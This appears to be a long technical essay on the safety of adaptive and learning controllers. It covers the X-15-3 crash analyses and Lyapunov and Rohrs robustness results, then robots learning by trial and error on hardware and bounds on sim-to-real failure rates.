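Barshi and colleagues put much of the responsibility outside the MH-96. Managers had not required testing of the probe for high-altitude conditions because they did not class it as flight-critical. Ground controllers saw erratic data from 10:31:07 onwards, but at 10:33:25 they were still telling Adams that he was in "real good shape". The flight would very likely have been recoverable if they had called it off when the signs of trouble were clear. The original investigators had speculated that Adams was susceptible to spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had impaired his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

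They do attribute the destruction of the aircraft itself to the oscillation, and they think Adams would probably have prevented it by switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to do. But that would have removed the adaptive gains, the notch filters and the rest of the electronics together, so their conclusion doesn't show which part was at fault.

In 1970, Thompson and Welsh attributed the loss only partly to adaptation, because faster actuators, or separate control surfaces for pitch and roll, would also have prevented it. But they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have worked despite such practical limits.

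A control surface that has reached its speed limit falls behind its command. According to NASA's 1971 report, this delay weakened the pitch damping in one of the two earlier incidents. On the last flight, the pitch gain was also too high for the air around the aircraft, which Thompson and Welsh attribute to large commands that kept the gain changer from lowering it. Adaptation also contributed to the spin, because electrical noise had lowered the gains on which the automatic thrusters depended. Thompson and Welsh say that the thrusters would have resisted the drift in heading if they had been working.

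Engineers developed the MH-96 through judgement and flight tests, without a mathematical proof that it was stable. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) argues that modern theory can supply such a proof. How much a proof would have helped depends on what it establishes.

### Lyapunov stability proofs

The standard method goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. For example, a pendulum with friction has the least energy when it hangs still, and its energy can only fall as it swings. We therefore know, without calculating its motion, that it can never swing higher than its starting energy allows. A Lyapunov proof extends this reasoning to other systems by using a function V that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and showing that V never increases as the system moves. The states with V below any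 given value then form a forward invariant set, since leaving it would require V to rise.

For an adaptive controller, V has to include the gain as well as the state. Take a machine with one state x, which should be zero, and an unknown constant a:

dx/dt = a·x + u

u = −k·x

dk/dt = γ·x²

The action u pushes x back towards zero with gain k, and k rises for as long as x is not zero, at a speed set by γ. If a is positive, the machine is unstable without control, like a pole balanced on end. Now let k* = a + 1, a gain that would certainly be enough, and define

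V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

The first term changes at the rate (a − k)x² and the second at the rate (k − k*)x². Their sum is

dV/dt = (a − k*)·x² = −x².

V never increases, so x and k both stay bounded, and a further step shows that x goes to zero. The controller doesn't require the value of a. The proof covers every starting state and every value of a, which no number of test flights could do.

### The Rohrs counterexample

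By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proofs of this type for a wide class of adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues then showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that controllers covered by such proofs could become unstable on real machines. They found no error in the mathematics, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the machine's dynamics, including its relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect. Every physical machine has fast dynamics that the model leaves out, such as the bending of parts and the lag of actuators, and is subject to disturbances, even if only hum from the mains supply.

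The one-state example shows how these two omissions work together. Let a = 1, and suppose the command passes through two lags of a tenth of a second each before it acts on the machine. The machine is then unstable for any k above about 16, whereas the model was stable for every k above 1, so nothing in the proof stopped k from rising. Without a disturbance, k might settle at a safe value. But if the sensor has a constant error, the reading never settles at zero and k keeps rising. With γ = 1 and a sensor error of 1, k passes 16 after about 20 minutes. The machine then starts to oscillate, the oscillation makes k rise faster, and control is lost.

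Rohrs and colleagues proved that a similar unlimited growth was possible in the standard algorithms. These change each gain by multiplying the error by another signal and adding up the product over time. If both contain an oscillation at the same frequency, the product is

a·sin(ωt + φ) · c·sin(ωt) = ½ac·cos φ − ½ac·cos(2ωt + φ),

where a and c are now the sizes of the two oscillations and φ is the shift between them. The second term averages out to zero. The first is constant, so unless it happens to be zero, its running total grows for as long as the oscillation lasts. A disturbance at any frequency can have this effect, and so can a command that oscillates at certain frequencies. The growing gain eventually excites the fast dynamics missing from the model. The argument from growing gain to instability was partly heuristic, and Rohrs and colleagues backed it with simulations.

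In 1983 Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs. The 1985 journal version limits that conclusion to the algorithms as published, and calls for work on how the adaptive systems already in use differed from the theoretical ones. It also discusses a possible remedy, keeping the machine's motion varied enough for the gains to settle. This makes the system tolerate some modelling error, but the amount may be extremely small.

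The MH-96 was not one of these algorithms. Its gain had a fixed maximum, and it lowered its gain when it detected the oscillation that Rohrs's controllers did not respond to. Rohrs's result therefore does not explain the 1967 crash, but it suggests that a proof would not have been enough to guarantee safety.

Researchers modified the algorithms in various ways to counteract the instabilities, according to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021). One modification is to cap the gains. In the example, a cap of 10 on k would keep it below the dangerous value of 16. But the repaired proof depends on information that the original didn't require, because to choose that cap, the designer has to know that a gain of 10 is enough to control the machine and that the lags are short enough to tolerate it.

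Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, still described robustness to unmodelled dynamics as a long-standing problem. They limited the adaptive parameters, which solved the problem for linear machines whose full state can be measured. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017), an MIT doctoral thesis, gives conditions under which all signals stay bounded from any starting point. But staying bounded is a weaker property than staying safe. The X-15-3 broke up even though its tail surfaces never exceeded their speed limit during the final oscillation.

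### Flying the accident again in simulation

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky had first tested their answer in a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They built a simulation of the X-15 from wind-tunnel and flight data and added a reconstruction of the MH-96. To represent the electrical disturbance, they cut the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80% after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and went into a spinning dive from which it did not recover. With their controller, which has a Lyapunov stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same failure.

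The result shows that the new controller can handle a severe loss of control power that the reconstructed MH-96 cannot. It is much weaker as an explanation of the 1967 crash. In their analysis of the flight data, Thompson and Welsh describe noise that lowered the gains and kept the thrusters off. Nothing in that analysis suggests that a tail surface lost 80% of its effect. The simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking and the recovery from the spin, and it used a simple automatic controller in place of a pilot who was misreading his instrument.

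The comparison also does not isolate the value of the proof. The new controller measured more of the aircraft's state than the MH-96 did, and it had a well-tuned conventional controller underneath, with gains calculated for ten points along the planned path. Dydek and colleagues list these differences among the reasons for its success. A controller with the same advantages but no proof might have done just as well.

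The most important gap is in the actuator model, which limits how far the tail surfaces can move, to 30° either way, but not how fast. The proof and the 2010 design also account for limits on the size of a movement but not its speed. The real surfaces spent the last seconds of the flight moving at their speed limit, and Thompson and Welsh thought that faster actuators would have prevented the problem. A stability proof covers only the effects in its model, and this one omits a limit that contributed to the aircraft's destruction.

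*Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) claims that with a modern controller all of the X-15's nearly 200 flights "would have been performed safely, without incident". The simulations don't support that claim. The thesis is more cautious about adaptive control in general, naming the lack of analytical safety margins as the main practical obstacle to putting adaptive controllers on aircraft. It calculates numerically how much time delay and structural bending its own design can tolerate, which are the kind of effects Rohrs had pointed to. The calculations would also have to include the tail's speed limit of 26 degrees per second to show whether the design would have saved the X-15-3.

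## Drones and walking robots that learned by crashing and falling

A single crash destroyed the X-15-3, but small robots can crash many times. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately flew a drone into obstacles about 11,500 times to collect examples of what it should avoid. Such experiments test the claim that real machines would break before they could learn by trial and error.

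### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby model with a built-in camera and a hull that protects the rotors. A program chose a random direction, flew the drone straight until it hit something, brought it back to its starting point and chose another direction. It repeated this until the drone couldn't recover from a collision by itself. The team flew the drone for more than 40 hours in 20 indoor environments. They trained a first version of the controller on the early crashes, then used it to fly the drone and collect more crashes in the situations where it still failed.

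The program labeled the images automatically, using an accelerometer to detect when each collision happened. It marked images from the start of a flight as safe and those just before the impact as unsafe, and ignored the ones in between. A neural network trained on these labels takes an image and estimates the probability that flying straight ahead is safe.

To steer, the program runs the network on the whole image, its left part and its right part to get the probabilities P(S), P(L) and P(R). If P(S) is above a threshold, the drone flies forward and turns right at a rate proportional to P(R) − P(L). Otherwise it stops and turns towards the side with the higher probability until the way ahead looks clear. Gandhi and colleagues wrote this rule by hand, so the drone learned only its perception. The experiment still bears on the claim because that learning came from trial and error on the real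 machine.

The table gives the average distance, in metres, that the drone flew before a collision, over five flights in each place. One comparison program steered using a network that estimates distances from a single image. The human pilots used a joystick and saw only the image from the drone's camera.

| Place | Trained on crashes | Distance estimates | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 27.9 | 3.1 | 84.0 |
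| Office floor (also used in training) | 54.0 | 14.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (also used in training) | 42.3 | 13.4 | 119.6 |
| Corridors with right-angled turns | 22.4 | 11.6 | 70.6 |
| Straight hallway | 115.2 | 24.9 | 95.7 |
| The same hallway with chairs | 86.9 | 25.5 | 69.3 |

The crash-trained drone did better than flying by distance estimates in every environment, and better than human pilots in the hallway, with and without chairs. The distance estimates wrongly showed glass as open space, whereas the crash data included collisions with glass. The learned controller was still far from optimal, since in one building the drone flew an average of only 22 metres before hitting something.

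The drone crashed about once every 12 seconds of flight. Its battery lasts five minutes in the air, so 40 hours of flying would take about 480 charges. Gandhi and colleagues don't say how many hulls they replaced, but the hulls were cheap and easy to change, and the paper calls the cost of catastrophic failure "negligible". The method depends on crashes being cheap because they are the data. The full set would cost $1,150 if each crash took 10 cents in parts, and more than a million dollars at $100 per crash.

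### Learning to walk with fewer falls

A walking robot doesn't need to collect falls in this way, so its designers can try to make them rarer and softer. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-legged robot called Minitaur that learned to walk without any simulation in about two hours, over roughly 400 attempts of up to ten seconds each. Although the policy had trained only on flat ground, it also coped with a slope, wooden blocks and steps in all ten trials of each.

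The team expected falls to "quickly damage the hardware". They set the motors to hold their positions only loosely, so the legs would yield on contact, and smoothed the policy's commands during the first 50 attempts. They report neither the number of falls nor any damage. A person had to reset the robot whenever it fell or ran out of room.

Their main contribution was a learning program that needed less data. The program maximizes the expected sum of

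r(x, u) − α log π(u | x),

where r is the reward and π(u | x) is the probability that the policy chooses action u in state x. The second term rewards the policy for acting unpredictably, and a larger α means more exploration. A good value of α differs from robot to robot, and finding it usually takes many complete training runs. Haarnoja and colleagues had the program adjust α as it learned, keeping the average randomness near a set level. They estimate that searching for α by hand would have taken about ten times as much data on a simulated Minitaur. On a real robot, the extra runs would also have meant extra falls.

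The Minitaur weighs about 7 kg, and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes it as mechanically simple and low-cost. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) removed most of the human work from a second experiment with the robot. It learned to walk forwards and backwards in the same session, so it could return from the edge of the training area by walking the other way, and a hand-written program stood it up after a fall. Two of three runs on flat ground needed no human intervention, and the third needed two manual resets, compared with hundreds in the 2018 experiment.

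Ha and colleagues also required the robot to stay within 15° of level in pitch and 30° in roll, on average. The program penalized tilting too far and adjusted the size of the penalty as it learned. In simulation, the robot learned to walk after about 40 falls with this constraint and more than 100 without it. The constraint reduces falls but doesn't prevent them, since the robot still has to fall before it learns what to avoid. The team protected the real robot with a box around its body and filtered out jerky commands to reduce wear on the motors.

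By 2022, a heavier robot could learn much faster. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 13 kg, to walk in roughly 20 minutes. It succeeded in all four runs on foam tiles and in one run each on a soft mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. The program updated its estimates 20 times between actions, which let it learn more from each step. A policy trained in simulation for the same robot had used about four and a half months of simulated experience.

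The team made exploration safer by limiting how far each joint could move from a default pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without this limit. On the real robot, a pose with more deeply bent legs led to fewer failures. The first reward they tried measured speed in the direction the robot's head was pointing, so the robot learned to dive onto its head. They corrected this by measuring speed along the ground. The robot wore a printed protective shell, and a separate learned policy stood it up after falls. Smith and colleagues give no count of falls and mention no breakage.

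Some researchers now build robots to learn by trial and error. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a 1.2 kg walking robot that costs about $2,200 in parts and learns to walk from scratch in about an hour. Its body and legs are 3D-printed, so users can easily replace broken parts. A $500 version uses plastic gears, and its motors wear out and overheat more easily, so a cheaper machine may fail more often during trial and error.

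### A recovery policy that takes over before a fall

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, a Google study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent any falls during learning. Two policies share control of the robot. A learner policy explores to earn reward, while a recovery policy only returns the robot to a stable stance.

The recovery policy takes over when the robot enters the safety trigger set, the states where it is close to falling but should still be able to recover. The A1 is in this set when its body is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, leans more than about 15°, moves sideways faster than half a metre per second, or rolls faster than about 29° per second.

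If the learner got control back too early, the two policies would keep interrupting each other. An approximate model of the dynamics, which tracks only the position, speed and rotation of the body, therefore predicts what would happen if the learner took over for the next w steps. The recovery policy acts at step k if either condition holds:

- the state x(k) is in the trigger set;
- the recovery policy acted at step k − 1, and the model predicts that the learner would enter the trigger set within w steps.

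Otherwise, the learner acts. The trigger set determines when the learner loses control, and the model is used only to determine when it gets control back. The learner loses some reward whenever the recovery policy acts, so it learns to avoid situations where that policy takes over.

In simulation, predicting further ahead reduced falls. While training on a "catwalk" gait, with the left and right feet close together, the robot fell 551 times with no prediction and 204 times with predictions reaching about a third of a second ahead. However, the recovery policy acted nearly twice as often with these predictions, and the learner earned slightly less reward.

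The team then trained a real A1 on three tasks:

| Task | Training time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard gait |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than usual |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | Up to four jumps while keeping its balance |

The paper reports fewer than five falls in the balancing task. The exact figure, four, comes from Google's blog post about the study, *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022).

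The real robot didn't use the model's predictions to switch policies, so they can't explain the low fall counts. The predictions took too much computation, so the team set w to zero and had the recovery policy act for one second at a time. The learner also had help from a conventional controller, which calculated the motor torques 250 times a second while the learner chose quantities such as the stepping frequency and the position of the feet. For the balancing task, the learner had already trained in simulation. The team had also tuned the trigger set on the real robot with a random policy before learning began, and the fall counts don't include that tuning.

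Even so, the recovery policy seems to have made a large difference. Yang and colleagues report that standard RL methods couldn't complete ten attempts on the real robot without a fall. An earlier method, Recovery RL, which uses a neural network to predict danger, also avoided falls at the start of the catwalk task. But its recovery policy left the learner little chance to practise, because it controlled the robot for 76% of the first batch of steps, compared with 7% for the new method.

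These results come from tests and do not guarantee safety. The paper includes a theorem, but it bounds how much model errors can worsen task performance, not how often the robot falls. The theorem also assumes linear dynamics, which the real robot doesn't have. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery policy occasionally fails to save the robot.

### A damage budget for a robot arm

Another approach is to accept mistakes but limit the harm they do. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, applied this to the arm of a PR2 robot that had to swirl a cup in a circle without spilling. The arm counts as unsafe whenever the cup tilts beyond a set angle. If p is the fraction of time steps that are unsafe, T the largest torque that any joint may apply, and D the damage budget, the arm must satisfy

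p · T ≤ D.

This assumes that damage happens only in unsafe states and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit. The arm starts with a low limit and may use more torque once it has shown that it makes few mistakes. After each batch of attempts, the program measures p and sets the next limit to

T = D / (p + Δ₁ + Δ₂).

The two added terms allow for a possible rise in p in the next batch. Δ₁ is the probability that the policy outputs a torque at or above the current limit. It is included because a higher limit would let the policy apply torques it has not yet tried. Δ₂ accounts for the latest change to the policy and is about 0.13 at the settings used. Both terms are calculated as if every new action were unsafe. With D = 0.5, the limit is 1 newton-metre if the sum in brackets is 0.5, and 2 newton-metres if it is 0.25.

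In the main simulated comparison, damage stayed within the budget with both terms and exceeded it when either was left out. In some other runs, damage exceeded the budget because the program estimated p from too few attempts. Held and colleagues then filled a real cup with almonds. In five tests of about eight minutes each, the arm spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with their method and 18.2 with no torque limit.

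The method requires the first torque limit to be lower than D, so that the budget would hold even if every step were unsafe. The real arm did not meet this condition because it had so much friction that the team started at 1.8 newton-metres, while D was 1.3. At that starting limit, the budget would hold only if the arm was unsafe less than about 72% of the time. It held in all three runs in which the team measured it.

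A limit on expected damage also allows a very damaging accident if it is rare enough. Reducing torque makes a machine safer only if the machine can move safely with less force. A robot arm can, but a walking robot with too little torque falls over.

### Ropes and padding for humanoid robots

Humanoid robots lose their balance more easily than four-legged ones. According to *SafeFall* (2025), falls do catastrophic damage to the sensors, motors and structure of full-scale humanoids. Researchers who train humanoids on hardware usually hang them from a fixed frame, which restricts their movement and often drags them off balance.

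In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the frame with a robot arm. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a 56 cm, 3.4 kg humanoid that costs less than $6,000. The arm measures the force on the ropes and follows the robot's horizontal movements. When the robot leans too far or pulls too hard, the arm lifts it and training restarts. The arm also sinks by 2 cm during training, so the robot gradually has to carry its own weight.

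The robot doubled its walking speed after 20 minutes of practice on a treadmill. It had already learned to walk in simulation, and on hardware the program adjusted only a short list of numbers that represent the robot's dynamics. The robot also learned to swing back and forth from scratch in 15 minutes, but it did this while hanging from the ropes, where it could not fall.

The support can distort what the robot learns. When Hu and colleagues kept the arm high throughout training, the reward rose quickly but collapsed once they lowered the arm, because the policy had come to depend on it. The arm can carry only 5 kg, so they propose an industrial arm or an overhead crane for full-size humanoids.

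Other researchers try to make falls less harmful. SafeFall predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and moves the robot to protect its most fragile parts. Its developers tested it on a full-scale Unitree G1 and expect it to allow "more aggressive experiments". In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid with soft protectors learned to absorb forward falls with its knees and upper limbs, and went through repeated trials without structural damage.

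### How many falls a robot can afford

In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) counted how often a humanoid would fall while learning to walk from scratch. They simulated the G1 and the Booster T1, one robot at a time, using only measurements that a real robot could make. Both robots learned to walk in about 13 minutes and fell about 440 times. Without two of the method's features, the robots fell more than 2,000 times on average, and half the runs did not produce a walking robot within 83 minutes. In the runs that succeeded, 99% of the falls came before the robot could walk, so faster learning also meant fewer falls.

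One of those features uses the robot's symmetry, so the robot can learn about steps to the right from steps to the left. The other makes the joints stiffer. Haarnoja and colleagues had made their Minitaur's joints less stiff to protect it, so on real hardware stiff joints might reduce the number of falls but increase the damage from each. Real sensors are also noisier than the simulated ones, which could slow learning.

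The number of falls a robot can survive depends on how often a fall breaks it. The survival calculation used for the rover would give a humanoid an even chance of getting through 440 falls undamaged if about one fall in 630 caused serious damage. For the same chance over 2,000 falls, the rate would have to be about one in 2,900. Resets also take time. A Minitaur takes about 12 seconds to stand up, and at that speed 440 resets would take nearly an hour and a half.

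Cheap drones and small walking robots have learned on hardware, and faster learning has extended this to the 13 kg A1, so machines don't always break before they learn. But these robots had protection, such as hulls, foam or loosely held joints, so the experiments don't show that they would have survived exploring without it. Researchers are also less likely to publish a project that ended with a broken robot.

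The claim is more plausible for large and expensive machines, although the evidence is indirect. It consists mainly of researchers' warnings and precautions, not records of broken robots. Haarnoja and colleagues said in 2018 that larger four-legged robots would need a safety layer before they could learn in this way, and Hu and colleagues still found few attempts to train humanoids directly on hardware. Researchers would have to publish how often falls damage full-size robots and what the repairs cost to show how much of this caution is due to breakage rather than the work of resetting heavy robots.

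## Humanoid robots trained in simulation: why success there does not establish safety

Developers of humanoid robots usually avoid costly falls by training in a simulator, where a fall breaks nothing and the robot can be reset instantly. The main danger then comes from the sim-to-real gap, the differences between the simulator and the real machine on which they later run the policy.

### How a humanoid learns to walk in simulation

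Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company used simulation to train its Figure 02 humanoid to walk. The simulator ran thousands of copies of the robot at once, each with different physical parameters, and produced years of walking data in a few hours. A single neural network learned to control all the copies as they walked over varied terrain, tripped, slipped and were shoved. The reward favoured keeping to the commanded speed, using little power, staying upright and moving like a person, with heel strikes and swinging arms.

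Figure then copied the network onto real robots without further tuning, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. A separate control loop on each robot corrects the joint torques at least a thousand times a second to make up for errors in the simulated motors. The company's video shows ten robots walking with the same network. Figure does not report how often the robots fell or how many hours they walked, so its account is evidence that transfer can work but does not show how often it fails.

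Varying the parameters in this way is domain randomization, which the loader's engineers also used. The training program looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from D.

Here ξ is a list of physical parameters such as mass and friction, J is the total reward on a robot with those parameters, and D is the distribution engineers choose for them. For the humanoid Digit, *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) describes drawing each value independently and uniformly from a preset range, varying the slopes and obstacles, and adding noise and delay to the sensor readings.

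The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that payload and friction are nearly impossible to measure accurately on a real robot. A common remedy is privileged learning, which has two stages. First, a teacher policy trains in simulation with the true friction and other hidden values as inputs. Then a student policy, which receives only a history of sensor readings, learns to imitate the teacher. This can work because the hidden values affect the readings. On a slippery floor, for example, a leg may move further than usual for the same torque.

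By 2026, researchers were using simulation to train humanoids for more than walking on two feet. *Locomotion Beyond Feet* (2026) combines RL with key poses designed by people so that a humanoid can get under chairs and over knee-high walls using its hands, knees and elbows.

### What simulators get wrong

A robot walks by pushing on the ground, and this contact is hard to simulate. Simulators often treat the foot and the floor as rigid and calculate the force between them in small time steps. Real soles and floors deform, and a foot that lands slightly early or on its edge receives a different push. Contacts elsewhere on the body have had less attention, though they matter most when a robot is falling. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) points out that most humanoid research covers walking and the use of the hands and neglects sitting, lying and getting up.

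Simulators often represent friction as a single number μ for each surface. A robot running at speed v on level ground needs a distance of at least v²/(2μg) to stop, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 metres per second, that is 6.4 metres if μ is 0.8 and 12.7 metres if μ is 0.4. A robot with only 6.4 metres to stop on the more slippery surface would still be moving at about 7 metres per second when it ran out of room.

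Motor delay matters because a standing robot is unstable. If its mass is centred 0.9 metres above the ground, an uncorrected lean can grow by about 7% in 20 milliseconds and 39% in 100 milliseconds. A correction that was the right size in the simulator may therefore be too small by the time a slower physical motor delivers it.

Engineers can easily add random noise to simulated sensors, but training with that noise alone does not prepare a policy for a sensor fault that causes a constant error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many readings, whereas a tilt sensor that always reads two degrees too high keeps causing the robot to lean off balance in the same direction.

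Wear and heat change the robot during use. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), Han Gang, an engineer at the Beijing company X-Humanoid, explains that swinging the arms rapidly can overheat a sprinting robot's shoulder joints. During a half-marathon, his team has to monitor hip temperature.

### How a policy comes to depend on the simulator's errors

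Selecting policies by their simulated scores also selects those that the simulator's errors happen to favour.

Suppose engineers use a simulator to compare 1,000 policies that would all do equally well on the real robot, and simulator errors shift each score at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring policy will look about 32 points better than it is. RL makes many more comparisons, and it can also exploit a consistent error. For example, if simulated feet grip too well, training can produce a gait that depends on the extra grip.

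Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, provide an example with numbers, on a cart with a pole hinged to it. They trained one policy in a simulator without noise. They trained another with random noise of 5% on the sensor readings, and noise on the commands equal to 1% of the physical limits. On the starting region that both policies shared, the policy trained without noise had a slightly better worst score in simulation, 452.6 points against 445.6. The real cart reversed the order:

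| Starting distance from the target | Settling time, trained without noise | Settling time, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 15.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 20 cm | 14.0 s | 1.4 s |
| 28 cm | 18.8 s | 1.7 s |

This is probably because the first policy depended on perfectly clean readings, which no real sensor provides. The simulated scores are only roughly comparable, since noise can lower a score. Simulation does sometimes rank policies correctly. For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the policy trained with noise had a better worst score in simulation and followed its course more accurately in reality.

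### What simulated success proves

The robotics company Figure writes that a policy trained in simulation "is guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". Even that claim is too strong, because successful simulated runs provide only a statistical bound on the failure rate in simulation.

Suppose a policy completes n new simulated runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and its true failure rate in the simulator is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce this record 5% of the time satisfies

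(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% confidence bound on the simulated failure rate. With 10,000 failure-free runs, it is 0.03%.

Extending this bound to the real robot requires a measure of how far the simulator is from reality. One such measure is total variation, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by at most e in total variation. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) restates the standard result that one can then draw the simulated and real next states as a pair so that they differ with probability at most e.

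Now imagine the simulated and the real robot starting from the same state under the same policy, with their outcomes paired in this way. As long as they are in the same state, they stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − e. They are therefore still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. Until they part, either both have failed or neither has. Their failure probabilities over H steps can therefore differ by at most

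1 − (1 − e)^H.

If e = 0.001 and H = 500, which is ten seconds for a controller that acts 50 times a second, the bound on the difference between the simulated and real failure rates is 39%. So 10,000 simulated runs without a failure bound the simulated failure rate at 0.03%, but the real rate only at about 39%.

The bound depends strongly on both numbers:

| Difference per step, e | Largest difference in failure rate over 10 seconds | Over 10 minutes |
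|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 4.9% | 95% |
| 0.00001 | 0.5% | 26% |

Further simulated runs wouldn't help, since they reduce only the 0.03%, and neither would a better calculation unless it used more information. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that the overlap between the two distributions can shrink by this factor at every step. In their example, the machine stays in a good state forever in one model, while in the other it has a small chance e at each step of moving to a bad state that it can never leave. The probability that the second machine has reached the bad state after H steps is exactly 1 − (1 − e)^H. A real equivalent would be a robot with a joint that can jam, whose simulator doesn't include jamming. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) had already proved the same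 limit for sequences of observations.

The simulated record does not rule out a real failure rate as high as 39%, but that is not the likely rate. The bound treats every difference between simulation and reality as if it caused a fall, whereas a good controller corrects most small differences. Differences between the two could also prevent falls, so the real failure rate could be zero.

Total variation can also exaggerate small simulation errors for machines that move continuously. If a simulator placed every foot exactly a hundredth of a millimetre from where it really lands, the two distributions might not overlap. Then e would be 1 and the bound 100%, although the error would be harmless. A useful bound must therefore account for how the controller responds to deviations, for example through a proof that a set of states stays forward invariant under every disturbance up to a known size.

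### A statistical certificate, tested on hardware

In their August 2026 paper, Curcio and colleagues try to get stronger evidence from simulated testing. Their method produces a policy and a region of starting states in which the policy has passed a statistical test.

The method begins with a simple controller that is provably safe on paper. The team approximates the machine with a linear model,

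x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k),

and calculates a controller u = F·x and a matrix P for which V(x) = xᵀPx falls at every step. By Lyapunov's argument, the states with V ≤ 1 form a forward invariant set, provided that the linear model is right. This set is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each number in the state.

A neural network then replaces the simple controller. The training program makes small random changes to the network's weights, tries each change and its opposite in the simulator, and moves the weights in the direction that scores better. It trains on a set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and concentrates on the worst ones. When the network breaks no limit in any of them, the program tests it on new random scenarios. If the network fails any of these, the program adds them to the training set, trains the network further,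 and restarts the test from the beginning. Once a network passes, the program stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the process. It stops when it can't find a passing network for any further stretch.

In the experiments, a network that passed was certified, with 99% confidence, to have at most a 1% probability of failure per run. A run counted as a failure if it broke a safety limit or scored below a stated minimum. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, 459 runs without a failure are enough for this certificate. For the cart, the safety limits included staying within 35 cm of the centre and keeping the pole within about 46° of upright.

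The certificate assumes that starting states are drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid, that disturbances follow the chosen distribution, that each run lasts a fixed time, and that the simulator is accurate. It includes no measurement of the difference between the simulator and the machine, so e from the previous argument remains unknown. The 99% figure also applies only to a single test. If the program tested 20 inadequate networks one after another, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 18%.

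In simulation, the method did much better than standard RL. The team compared it with four versions of soft actor-critic, a widely used RL algorithm, all trained with domain randomization. The table gives the percentage of simulated scenarios in which each policy broke a safety limit, first in the original ellipsoid and then in the enlarged one.

| Training method | Cart, original | Cart, enlarged | Quadrotor, original | Quadrotor, enlarged |
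|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| RL with a reward based on Lyapunov's method | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| RL with adjustable penalties for violations | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| RL that adds corrections to the simple controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |
| New method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards of all four RL programs had levelled off at similar values by the end of training. A policy can therefore have a good average reward and still fail often, even in simulation. But training the quadrotor policy with the new method took 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores, compared with about 10 hours on one core for each of the others.

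The enlarged ellipsoid had 6.14 times the original volume for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. These figures differ mainly because the cart's state has four numbers and the quadrotor's has twelve. In both cases, the region grew by an average of about 57% along each axis.

Curcio and colleagues tested the networks trained with and without noise, along with the simple linear controller, on hardware, both in calm conditions and with a powerful fan blowing. Even with the fan on, the network trained with noise settled the cart in less than two seconds. The linear controller took more than 18 seconds in five of six conditions. The quadrotors flew between set points in a 4 by 4 by 2.5 metre cage, with cameras tracking their position. Both networks worked with the fan on, but the linear controller failed, although it was the only one of the three with a mathematical proof. Curcio and colleagues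 attribute its failure to the wind combined with the mismatch between its model and the real drone.

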